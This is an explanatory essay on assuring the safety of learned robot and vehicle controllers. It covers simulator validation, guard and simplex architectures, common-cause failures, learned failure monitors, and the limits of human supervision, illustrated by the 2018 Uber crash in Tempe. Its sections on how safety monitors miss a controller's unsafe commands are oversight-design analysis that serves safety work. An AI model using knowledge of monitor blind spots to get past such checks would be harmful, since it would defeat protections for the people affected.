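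A curve that allows for more extreme behaviour produced 3.1 crashes per million miles, which Chen and colleagues describe as consistent with the real rate. Judging by their significance test, this figure rests on roughly four simulated crashes, so it is compatible with anything from about 0.8 to 8 per million. The new curve's crash rate is of the right order of magnitude, which is much better than zero, but a regulator could not use it to tell whether a car is 20% safer than a human driver.

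Another approach is to adjust the simulator until it produces the right number of crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) sets the frequency of human errors, such as inattention, so that the rate, types and locations of simulated crashes match five years of records from Michigan. A later account of the method, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), acknowledges the simplifying assumption that doubling the frequency of an error doubles the crashes it causes. Agreement with the Michigan records can't then test the simulator, because the developers tuned it to agree. The records also describe traffic made up of human drivers, who may react differently to a driverless car that brakes unexpectedly.

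### Correcting a simulator with real trials

If a simulator is biased but still informative, a small number of real trials can measure the bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, developed a method called SureSim for this purpose. The testers draw a large set of cases, simulate all of them, and pick some at random to run on the real robot as well. The estimate is

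average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired cases.

The first experiment used a robot arm whose controller had learned to put a tomato on a plate and now had to handle other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Each attempt scored from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success, with partial credit in between. On 60 objects tested both ways, the controller averaged 0.246 in reality and 0.188 in simulation, so the simulator underestimated the real average by 0.058. On up to 700 further simulated objects, the controller averaged 0.174. Adding 0.058 to that gives an estimated real-world average of about 0.23.

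Adding simulated runs narrowed the 90% confidence interval from a width of 0.187 with real trials alone to 0.16. Badithela and colleagues estimate that this saved over 25% of the hardware trials needed to reach the same precision without simulation. They repeated the exercise with π0, a general-purpose controller that they had trained further on seven objects.

| Experiment | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Hardware trials saved |
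|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato controller, other objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

The two columns of variances, which measure how widely results scatter, explain the savings. With real trials alone, the margin of error depends on the scatter of the real scores, but with SureSim and plenty of simulation, it depends on the scatter of the differences between real and simulated scores. Subtracting the simulated score removes much of the variation when the robot struggles with the same objects in simulation and reality, but only adds the simulator's noise when the two scores are unrelated. Running still more simulations cannot help, because the number of real trials limits how precisely the bias can be known. In one check with up to 50,000 simulated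 runs, the gains had run out by about 5,000.

The last row matters most for safety. π0 averaged 0.98 in those real trials, so there was hardly any variation for a simulator to predict. A robot fit for a hospital should also succeed nearly every time, so a simulator would have to predict which few handovers go wrong. The method helps even less with serious failures, because measuring the simulator's bias would require real trials in which the robot injures people. Although it can reduce the number of real trials needed to measure an ordinary success rate, it can't shorten the 3 million robot-hours.

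The guarantee also assumes that the paired cases are a random sample of all the cases. In these experiments, the extra simulated objects came from a library of 3D models, not from the collection of real objects. With four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.77 on the library objects in simulation but 0.82 on simulated copies of the real ones. The corrected estimate is about 0.78, although the robot's average in real trials was 0.825. The calculation cannot show whether chance or a different mix of objects caused the gap. A hospital should draw the paired objects and the extra simulated ones from the same inventory.

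### Putting the simulator to the test

A regulator can test a simulator by comparing its predictions with the results of real trials. Before the trials, the maker freezes the simulator and submits its prediction for each one. Afterward, the assessor counts how often the predictions matched the results. Here is a hypothetical result for 200 handovers.

| Invented credibility test | Real robot succeeds | Real robot fails |
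|---|---|---|
| Simulator predicts success | 180 | 6 |
| Simulator predicts failure | 6 | 8 |

The simulated and real success rates are both exactly 93%, and the simulator's predictions are right 94% of the time, but it misses 6 of the 14 real failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting all four combinations of simulated and real passes and failures, and separating routine cases from those near the line between passing and failing, where a small timing difference can change the result. With only 14 failures, the share that the simulator misses could be between about 18% and 71%, so the regulator should include many difficult handovers in the comparison.

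The trials should also use scenarios that the developers didn't have while adjusting the simulator. These scenarios should contain new objects and rooms. Badithela and colleagues tuned the simulated lighting until their controller performed as well as possible in simulation. That is a sensible way to reduce a visual mismatch in research, but a company that did it after seeing the regulator's trials could make its simulator fit only those trials. Agreement between two simulators can't replace the trials, since both may model friction with the same error.

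UN rules on automated driving already require manufacturers to combine simulation with track and road tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The EU regulation on driverless vehicles (EUR-Lex) requires the manufacturer to state the simulator's scope and limits and list the scenarios used to validate it. The manufacturer must also justify how far the simulator's results may differ from reality and add safety margins for the remaining uncertainty. The authority may run physical tests to check, but the manufacturer proposes the tolerance, and the regulation gives no general figure for it.

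*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises the EU rules as general and qualitative. It also says that established methods of assessing credibility, including these rules, were designed for single models, but a simulator combines many. For example, a camera model and an arm model can each be accurate, but if the delay between them is wrong, the simulated robot can stop in time when the real one would not. The prediction test above avoids some of this difficulty because it assesses the whole simulator by its results.

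A simulator also needs stated limits beyond which its results do not count. Euro NCAP's rules for virtual car safety tests, for instance, allow idealised perception, in which the car's software receives correct information about its surroundings. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that passing such a test does not show that the car would detect a pedestrian. For a robot with arms, the maker should state at least which kinds of contact, soft objects and human behaviour the simulator can reproduce, and name the physical trials that cover everything else.

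### Roads and hands

Simulation can provide more of the evidence for cars than for robots that handle objects. Developers have recordings of traffic from several continents and police records of crashes, so they can at least check whether simulated drivers brake hard or collide about as often as real ones. A car also has to avoid touching anything except the road, so until a crash occurs, the simulator must model tyres, brakes and sensors well, but not how a bumper bends.

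But the logs can't show how other drivers would have reacted if the driverless car had behaved differently from the original driver. If developers replay a recording and the driverless car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind it still moves as it did in the recording. To simulate a realistic response, developers need a model of human reactions, which brings back the problem of rare behaviour. Lambertenghi and colleagues also cite studies in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system.

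A robot arm's task involves touching objects, and whether a cup slips depends on friction, the grip, the softness of the material and a few millimetres in the position of a finger. Badithela and colleagues note that even a real robot can succeed once and fail the next time from seemingly the same starting position, which limits how well any simulator can predict a single attempt. There are also no records, comparable to the crash records, of how often patients grab a robot's wrist, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that anyone can list human behaviour exhaustively before deployment.

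RoboLab, a simulated benchmark from Yang and colleagues, shows progress in simulating easier objects. It ranked four controllers in the same order as RoboArena's physical trials. This is encouraging, but a random order would match about 4% of the time, because there are only 24 ways to rank four controllers. Even the best controller completed just 28% of RoboLab's tasks. The benchmark includes only rigid objects on a table, not cloth, cables or bags, and few of its tasks need precise control of force. It therefore doesn't test how a hospital robot would handle blankets, drip lines or contact with patients' skin.

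The regulator could therefore give simulation different weight for different parts of the invented robot's job. Driving its base along a corridor resembles road driving, so if the simulator passes the prediction test in several real wards, simulation could replace some of the physical driving trials. For handing a drink to a patient, simulation should be used to choose which trials to run first, and the success rate should come from real handovers. In either case, a simulated failure should count against the robot until the maker shows on the real machine that it was a false alarm.

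## Can a separate safety system reduce what the model must prove?

The hypothetical hospital robot's controller issues 10,000 unsafe commands per million hours, but the limit is one serious failure in that time. The maker could try to train a far better controller or add an independent guard, usually a simpler system, that can block a command or stop the machine.

Engineers already use guards with components they can't verify. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), Lui Sha, who devised one of the best-known designs, gives the example of a pump that releases morphine when a patient presses a button. Nobody can verify the patient's judgement, but the pump can still be safe if it limits the dose however often the patient presses. A robot's guard might similarly limit speed and force, or keep the arm away from people. The guard doesn't have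 to be able to deliver a drink, so it can be small enough to check thoroughly.

### Keeping the arm at a distance

Many industrial arms work near people under speed-and-separation monitoring. A safety system uses a sensor to measure the distance to the nearest person, and slows or stops the arm before that distance becomes too short for the arm to stop without contact. Under the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, the minimum distance is the sum of six terms. In an invented example, an arm moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and then takes 0.3 seconds to brake.

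| Term | Invented arm |
|---|---|
| Person's approach at 1.6 m/s while the arm reacts and brakes | 0.80 m |
| Arm's movement before braking starts | 0.20 m |
| Arm's movement while braking | 0.15 m |
| Reach into the monitored area before the sensor responds | 0.10 m |
| Error in the person's measured position | 0.15 m |
| Error in the arm's measured position | 0.01 m |
| Minimum distance | 1.41 m |

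The sum doesn't depend on the controller's task, so the same guard works with any controller that keeps the arm within its speed limit. But it also depends on how fast a person is assumed to move. When nothing measures the person's actual speed, the specification assumes 1.6 metres per second, or 2 metres per second within half a metre of the robot. Someone who runs or falls towards the arm may be faster.

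A robot has to come closer than 1.41 metres to hand someone a drink. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods…*, combined distance monitoring with a second safeguard, which slows the robot arm when a person comes too close so that a collision would stay within the specification's force and pressure limits for the body part. Those limits would probably need to be lower for frail patients in a hospital than for factory workers.

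Bricher and Müller also replaced the usual laser scanner with a depth camera and neural networks that recognise people. The best version finished a screwdriving job over 15% faster than the scanner-based system. But in some poses the networks did not detect the person at all, and the experiment involved only one person and one task. Bricher and Müller describe it as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system. A laser scanner stops the arm for a trolley as well as for a patient, which wastes time, but the scanner is much easier to verify. If the safety system relies on a learned model to find people, that model must also be shown to be reliable, which is much of the problem a separate system was supposed to avoid.

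### Switching to a simpler controller

Sha's "simplex" design adds a verified backup controller. The learned controller normally runs the machine, while a monitor checks each command before it is carried out. The monitor allows a command if the backup could still keep the machine safe afterward. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The monitor therefore only has to check whether the machine could recover from a command, not whether the command is right.

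Sha cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler one can handle. Engineers using this kind of design have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simpler backup or the switching software, that the backup always runs on time, and that it works despite the faults it is there to handle.

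A separate safety system can reduce performance. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the learned controller can operate only within the range from which the backup is proven to recover. They enlarged this range for mobile robots by switching between several backups. The design kept the robots safe when the researchers introduced faults and when a controller trained by imitation was in charge.

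Some machines have no backup simple enough to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification with checks during operation. Before accepting a command, such a system can compute an escape route from the state the command would produce and check that the route is safe. If the route fails the check, the machine follows the last one that passed. In a case study of groups of F-16 aircraft, the method provably prevented collisions even though neural-network controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. Such a proof depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

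A regulator can begin by asking, as *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) does, whether there is a set of conditions that is safe, leaves the machine useful, and is easier to assure than the model itself. Such a set exists for driving along a corridor, because the guard can require more clear floor ahead than the robot needs to stop. One is harder to find for handing over a drink, because the robot has to come within reach of the patient's hands.

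### The guard calculation

Suppose the invented robot's guard misses one unsafe command in 10,000, and every missed command does serious harm. The rate of serious failures is then

1/100 per hour × 1/10,000 = 1 per million hours,

which is exactly the limit. By the zero-failure rule, about 30,000 demands on the guard without a miss would support its miss rate at 95% confidence.

Engineers can test the guard by deliberately sending the arm towards a dummy hand and checking that the guard stops it. If each test takes a minute, ten robots can finish 30,000 tests in 50 hours each, whereas the original test would take the fleet of 100 robots 15 years. Waiting for the controller to produce 30,000 unsafe commands on its own would save no time, because at one per 100 hours that would take 3 million hours.

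The maker must also measure how often the controller issues unsafe commands, but these are common enough to count. In 10,000 robot-hours, which the fleet works in under three weeks, the controller would issue about 100. The upper confidence bound on the rate would be about 1.2 per 100 hours, so the guard would have to be slightly more reliable than calculated.

A guard also helps with updates, because its software stays the same when the maker retrains the controller, and the maker can reuse some of the evidence about it. But the share of unsafe commands the guard misses depends on which ones the controller sends, and retraining can change those. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found in experiments with a simulated vehicle that improving the controller could make the safety monitor less effective. Some training made the controller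 safer on its own but made the vehicle, with both controller and monitor, less safe.

In the hospital example, retraining might cut the controller's unsafe commands from 10,000 to 2,000 per million hours but introduce a few of a kind that the guard doesn't detect. If the guard then misses four per million hours instead of one, the robot is four times as dangerous, even though the controller issues a fifth as many unsafe commands. The maker should therefore test the guard after each update against the unsafe commands that the new controller produces.

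### When one condition defeats both

Multiplying the two rates assumes that the guard is no more likely to miss a command when the controller is failing. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why this assumption is usually wrong. Some situations are harder than others, so a failure in one system suggests that the situation is hard and that the other system may fail too. The two systems may not fail independently even if separate teams build them.

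Suppose low sun dazzles the cameras of both the hypothetical robot's controller and its guard for two hours a year, or one working hour in 1,000. The controller issues unsafe commands ten times as often as usual in the glare, so about one in 100 of all its unsafe commands occurs then, and the guard misses all of these.

| Invented hospital robot, if every missed command does serious harm | Serious failures per million hours |
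|---|---|
| No guard | 10,000 |
| Guard misses 1 in 10,000, independently of the controller | 1 |
| The same guard, but glare blinds it for 1 in 100 unsafe commands | 101 |

The fleet would have about 20 serious failures a year instead of one every five years. This is a common-cause failure, in which one condition makes two safeguards fail at once. Tests in a hall with fixed lighting would have missed the problem, but if the testers had spread their 30,000 staged demands evenly over the year's working hours, about 30 would have taken place in the glare and exposed it.

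Two systems can also fail together because they rely on the same mistaken idea. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340, two of whose engines ran out of fuel in 2005 while other tanks still held plenty. An independent monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. Both had faults, but the system still classified one as healthy. The same mistaken definition of "healthy" stopped the fuel from flowing and blocked the warning.

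Littlewood and Rushby propose a more cautious formula for a system with a guard:

rate of serious failures ≤ M + F × P

M is the rate of failures from anything the controller and guard share, F is the controller's rate of unsafe commands from other causes, and P is the probability that the guard has any design fault that could make it miss one of those commands. We can multiply F by P because the guard either has such a fault or doesn't, and knowing which wouldn't help us predict when the controller will fail. The formula is cautious because it counts a guard with any such fault as missing every unsafe command.

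Littlewood and Rushby consider a P of one in 1,000 a relatively modest claim for a very simple monitor. With that P, the hospital robot could have up to ten serious failures per million hours even if M were zero. The maker would need either a controller ten times more reliable or stronger evidence about the guard. A mathematical proof that a few hundred lines of code enforce a force limit could provide that evidence, but nobody could make a comparable claim for a neural network that recognises people.

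M is harder to estimate. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviews about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It recommends assuming that 11 to 20% of component failures share a cause with another failure, depending on the type of safety equipment. The industry's handbook had assumed 5 to 7%. These figures are for similar components, such as two gas detectors of the same type, so the share should be lower for a guard that works differently from the controller. But the hospital robot reaches its limit if just one unsafe command in 10,000 shares a cause with a guard failure, so the share would have to be at least a thousand times lower.

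A regulator can look for shared causes in several ways:

- The maker lists everything the controller and guard have in common. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that apparently separate sensors may share clocks, calibration, processors, power supplies or training data. The list should also include maintenance, since one technician can misalign both cameras.
- Testers degrade each shared item while sending the robot unsafe commands. They might dim the lights, smear the lenses, delay the network or lower the voltage. Gao and colleagues recommend testing safeguards together as well as singly, because one sensing or timing fault can invalidate both the decision to allow a movement and the fallback.
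- Testers recreate the situations in which the controller really did issue unsafe commands, and check whether the guard works in them.

The last test is the most revealing but the slowest. If the guard works in all 100 situations collected in 10,000 hours, up to 3% of such situations could still defeat it, which is 300 times the limit. Repeating each situation 300 times would give 30,000 tests but still cover only 100 situations. To rule out shared causes by testing alone, the maker would again need about 3 million hours of operation.

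The guard therefore reduces the testing needed only if engineers can argue convincingly from the design that it fails for different reasons than the model does. That argument is fairly strong for a force limit that runs on its own processor and uses sensors in the arm's joints, since glare doesn't affect it, but weak for a second camera with a second neural network.

### What a guard cannot see

A guard that checks only speed, force and joint angles cannot distinguish pouring hot tea into a cup from pouring it onto a patient's hand, because the movement is the same. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about handing someone a knife, where a guard that prevents collisions cannot detect that the object is dangerous.

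If one in ten of the invented robot's unsafe commands depended on context in this way, 1,000 per million hours would get past even a perfect speed and force guard. The maker should therefore calculate the guard's effect separately for each kind of harm, and count the guard only against dangers it can detect.

A guard that is given a description of the scene can check more, but the description may be wrong. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that if the perception system misses a pedestrian, later reasoning can be formally correct but based on a scene that doesn't match the real one. It's often easier to remove the danger. If a hospital serves lukewarm drinks in lidded cups and keeps knives away from the robot, it no longer needs a guard that can recognize hot drinks or knives.

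### Guardrails for decisions as well as movements

Many useful tasks can't be made harmless this way. Kim and colleagues argue that robots built on large general-purpose models need guards for three kinds of safety. Action safety covers physical limits such as force and collisions. Decision safety concerns whether an action makes sense in context, and human-centred safety concerns whether the robot's behaviour fits what people intend and expect.

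In one proposed design, monitors assess risk and send their assessments to two gates. A decision gate can reject a plan or ask the user to clarify it, and an action gate can change or block the resulting movements. The model must not be able to bypass either gate. The safety system should share no parameters or training objectives with the model, and as little training data as possible.

One of their examples is a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop while still holding the pan. Under their design, the monitor responds to the danger by increasing the minimum distance that the action gate enforces, perhaps from 0.3 metres to 1 metre, and the robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away.

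The argument against relying on a single guard is convincing, but Kim and colleagues support their design with worked examples rather than experiments, and they call for benchmarks to test it. They also concede that a guard built on a large model may fail together with the model it checks, because even models from different companies can share training data. Such guards can be slow, so the action gate may have to act cautiously while the decision gate is still working.

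In tests, learned monitors fall far short of the reliability that the hospital calculation requires. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor that raises an alarm when the robot's observations look unfamiliar and its proposed actions are unusually uncertain. The monitor predicted 91% of failures. Requiring only one of the two signs makes it more sensitive but causes more false alarms.

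*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a monitor that reads a controller's internal activity. When a physical robot performed a task with cups, the best version of the monitor caught 8 of 14 failures, with one false alarm. It caught all six attempts that failed on the second cup but none of the four that failed on the first, because those attempts stopped before reaching any state the monitor had learned. Because the test included only 14 failures, the monitor's true detection rate could be from about 29% to 82%.

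These monitors predict task failures, most of which hurt nobody. But if a controller issued 10,000 unsafe commands per million hours and a guard on a hospital machine missed 9% of them, 900 would get through. A learned monitor can add protection, but it cannot yet justify accepting a much less reliable controller.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

A guard that stops the machine helps only if stopping is safe. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), an alarm sets a robot arm's motion command to zero and locks its joints, abandoning the task for safety. That is reasonable for an arm bolted to a bench, unless somebody's hand is trapped under it, but a humanoid that has to balance may fall over if it stops this way.

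Suppose the invented hospital robot walked on two legs, and one emergency stop in 1,000 made it fall on somebody and seriously injure them. Even if the guard caught all 10,000 unsafe commands per million hours, its stops would cause ten serious failures in that time, ten times the limit. Any false alarms would add more. For such a machine, the regulator has to count the harm the guard causes as well as the harm it prevents.

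*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests responses that depend on the situation, such as retreating, finding stable support, reducing force or putting down the load. These responses must also work after something has gone wrong. Gao and colleagues note that a robot can set down a mug only if a suitable surface is within reach. A humanoid that crouches instead of cutting its power still needs a working balance controller, so the maker's evidence for the guard must cover that controller.

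In flight, the backup has to keep the aircraft flying. A small drone can hover while it waits for help, but only until its battery runs low. False alarms can also be dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 1997 American Airlines flight with a monitor that was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of a failed data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the automatic reset blanked the main instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The monitor had followed its specification exactly, so a proof that its code was correct would not have prevented this.

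The safe response for a surgical robot can change from one moment to the next. Before contact, the robot can withdraw the tool. During a cut, withdrawing might tear tissue that has moved, and locking the tool in place might tear it when the patient breathes. A clamp on a bleeding vessel has to stay closed. The maker therefore needs to specify and test a fallback for each step of the operation.

Some failures happen too quickly for any fallback to help. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) proposes that robots estimate how much harm a sudden fault would do in each position and choose actions that limit it. For example, a hospital robot could carry a heavy tray low and beside the bed instead of over the patient, so that if a motor fails, the tray falls on the floor.

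## How reliably do people catch a machine's mistakes?

In this hypothetical example, the hospital could also have a person supervise the robot and give them a button that stops the arm. To prevent an injury, the supervisor has to be watching when the controller issues an unsafe command, notice that something is wrong, understand what the arm is about to do, decide to stop it, and press the button in time.

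If a supervisor has a 95% chance of succeeding at each of the five steps, given success at the earlier ones, the chance of completing all five is 0.95⁵, or 77%. About 2,300 of the controller's 10,000 unsafe commands per million hours would still get through. To match a guard that misses one unsafe command in 10,000, the supervisor could fail at each step no more than about once in 50,000 attempts.

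### Why good machines get poor supervision

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a process deprives operators of the practice they need to control it when the automation fails. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left operators the rest, including most emergencies. Manual skills fade without use, so even experienced operators gradually lose them if they only monitor the plant. They then have to take over when the plant is already malfunctioning and controlling it takes unusual skill.

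An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do this.

Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also can't check a computer's decisions one by one if the computer decides faster and takes more into account than a person can. Someone supervising a robot can at best judge whether its movements look acceptable.

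Later research supports much of this. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed that research in its accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Researchers have found "automation complacency", or inadequate monitoring of an automated system, in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aircraft accidents. It is less severe in simple tasks, but people are worse at detecting failures when the system seldom fails.

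### Rare things are easy to miss

A supervisor can look in the right direction and still miss the problem. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues devised in 2005. Volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, but about 30% when only one bag in 100 did.

Professionals also miss more problems when problems are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in daily work and 12% in that session. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists similar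 findings for airport screeners, and for drivers, who notice road hazards less often when they become rare.

People can be much worse at detecting extremely rare targets. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* used data from a game in which players search luggage for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

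The hypothetical hospital robot carries out 50 tasks in eight hours and issues one unsafe command per 100 hours. That is one unsafe command in 625 tasks, or 0.16%, close to the frequency of the game's rarest items. Suppose an earlier controller issued ten times as many unsafe commands, and supervisors detected them as reliably as the players detected illegal items.

| Invented hospital robot | Earlier controller | Improved controller |
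|---|---|---|
| Unsafe commands per million hours | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that supervisors notice | 92% | 27% |
| Unsafe commands that they miss | 8,000 | 7,300 |

The controller has become ten times better, but its supervisors miss almost as many unsafe commands as before.

The game's detection rates may not apply to robots. A lurching arm is easier to notice than a small object in a crowded bag, but a cup of the wrong medicine may not be. Standard search experiments also use still displays, whereas a lifeguard, for example, has to monitor a moving scene (Paavola and Moore, 2025, *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task*).

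The causes of the misses suggest that supervising a robot could be harder in some ways than searching a still picture. People who rarely find anything start answering "nothing there" too quickly, and they stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering thoughts. A robot's supervisor may also have only a moment to notice a mistake, whereas someone searching a still picture can look again.

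### Judging whether the machine is wrong

A supervisor who notices something odd still has to decide whether the machine or their own judgement is wrong. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23.

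Whether combining people's judgement with an AI model's improved accuracy depended on which was better at the task. In one study, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and a model with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In the same study, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the model with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the model at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. If so, human judgement adds the most when the controller is weak, and may do harm once the controller is better than its supervisor.

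These experiments predate most of today's AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among its studies from 2022 and 2023. But in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis in October with experiments on generative AI. In the 171 comparisons that included AI alone, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35, so the loss has not disappeared as models have improved.

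In most of the experiments, however, the person was more like a doctor receiving advice than a nurse with a stop button. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. The results also concern average performance, and a supervisor who needlessly interrupts 50 handovers but prevents one broken wrist might lower the robot's average score and still be worth having.

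Safety depends more on what people do when the AI is wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises an experiment in which radiologists assessed breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. In another experiment, recruiters given a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one.

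A learned controller can make mistakes that look like correct actions. A robot arm can pick up the wrong patient's cup as smoothly as the right one, so a supervisor would have to know which cup was right to notice the mistake.

### Acting in time

Driving research has the most data on how quickly people can step in. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. On average, drivers took 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or a critical event. Averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from a test that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

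Drivers take longer to respond when they have more time. They averaged 3.95 seconds in the least urgent situations and 2.25 seconds in the most urgent. A slow response in a test with little urgency therefore does not show that drivers cannot respond quickly.

The averages probably make drivers look more dependable than they are. Almost all the studies used simulators, and the results excluded drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues also warn that crash risk depends on the slowest responses rather than the average. They found that response times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer.

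At 1 metre per second, the invented robot's arm would travel 2.7 metres in the average take-over time of 2.72 seconds, and 69 centimetres in the shortest average. A nurse with a thumb on the button might react faster than a driver whose feet are off the pedals. But nobody can reliably stop an arm in time when it is already within reach of a patient, unless it moves slowly. At 10 centimetres per second, it would travel 27 centimetres in the average take-over time.

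### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Its only occupant was an operator whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras.

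The sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
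| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operators often encountered such pedestrians and trained for them.

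The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard, without alerting the operator during that time. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the car would only slow gradually and sound an alert. Uber was relying on the operator to deal with such emergencies, but the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

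The operator was streaming a television show on her phone at the bottom of the centre console. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. On her previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

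Uber would have found few warning signs in the operator's work record. She had completed three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and received an award for her performance a few months earlier.

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking could have made up for the operator's inattention, but Uber's system turned both off whenever it was driving. It did so because the Volvo and Uber radars were likely to interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

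About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Zhang and colleagues' statistical model supports this, though only narrowly if the operator had just 2 seconds. It implies that a driver who is supervising partial automation, watching the road and given no audible warning takes an average of about 1.8 seconds to react in an urgent situation.

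The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, possibly because of drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Watching television is more deliberate than letting one's mind wander, as in the search experiments, but Uber's design left nobody else to react when the operator looked away.

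### Several robots, or one at a distance

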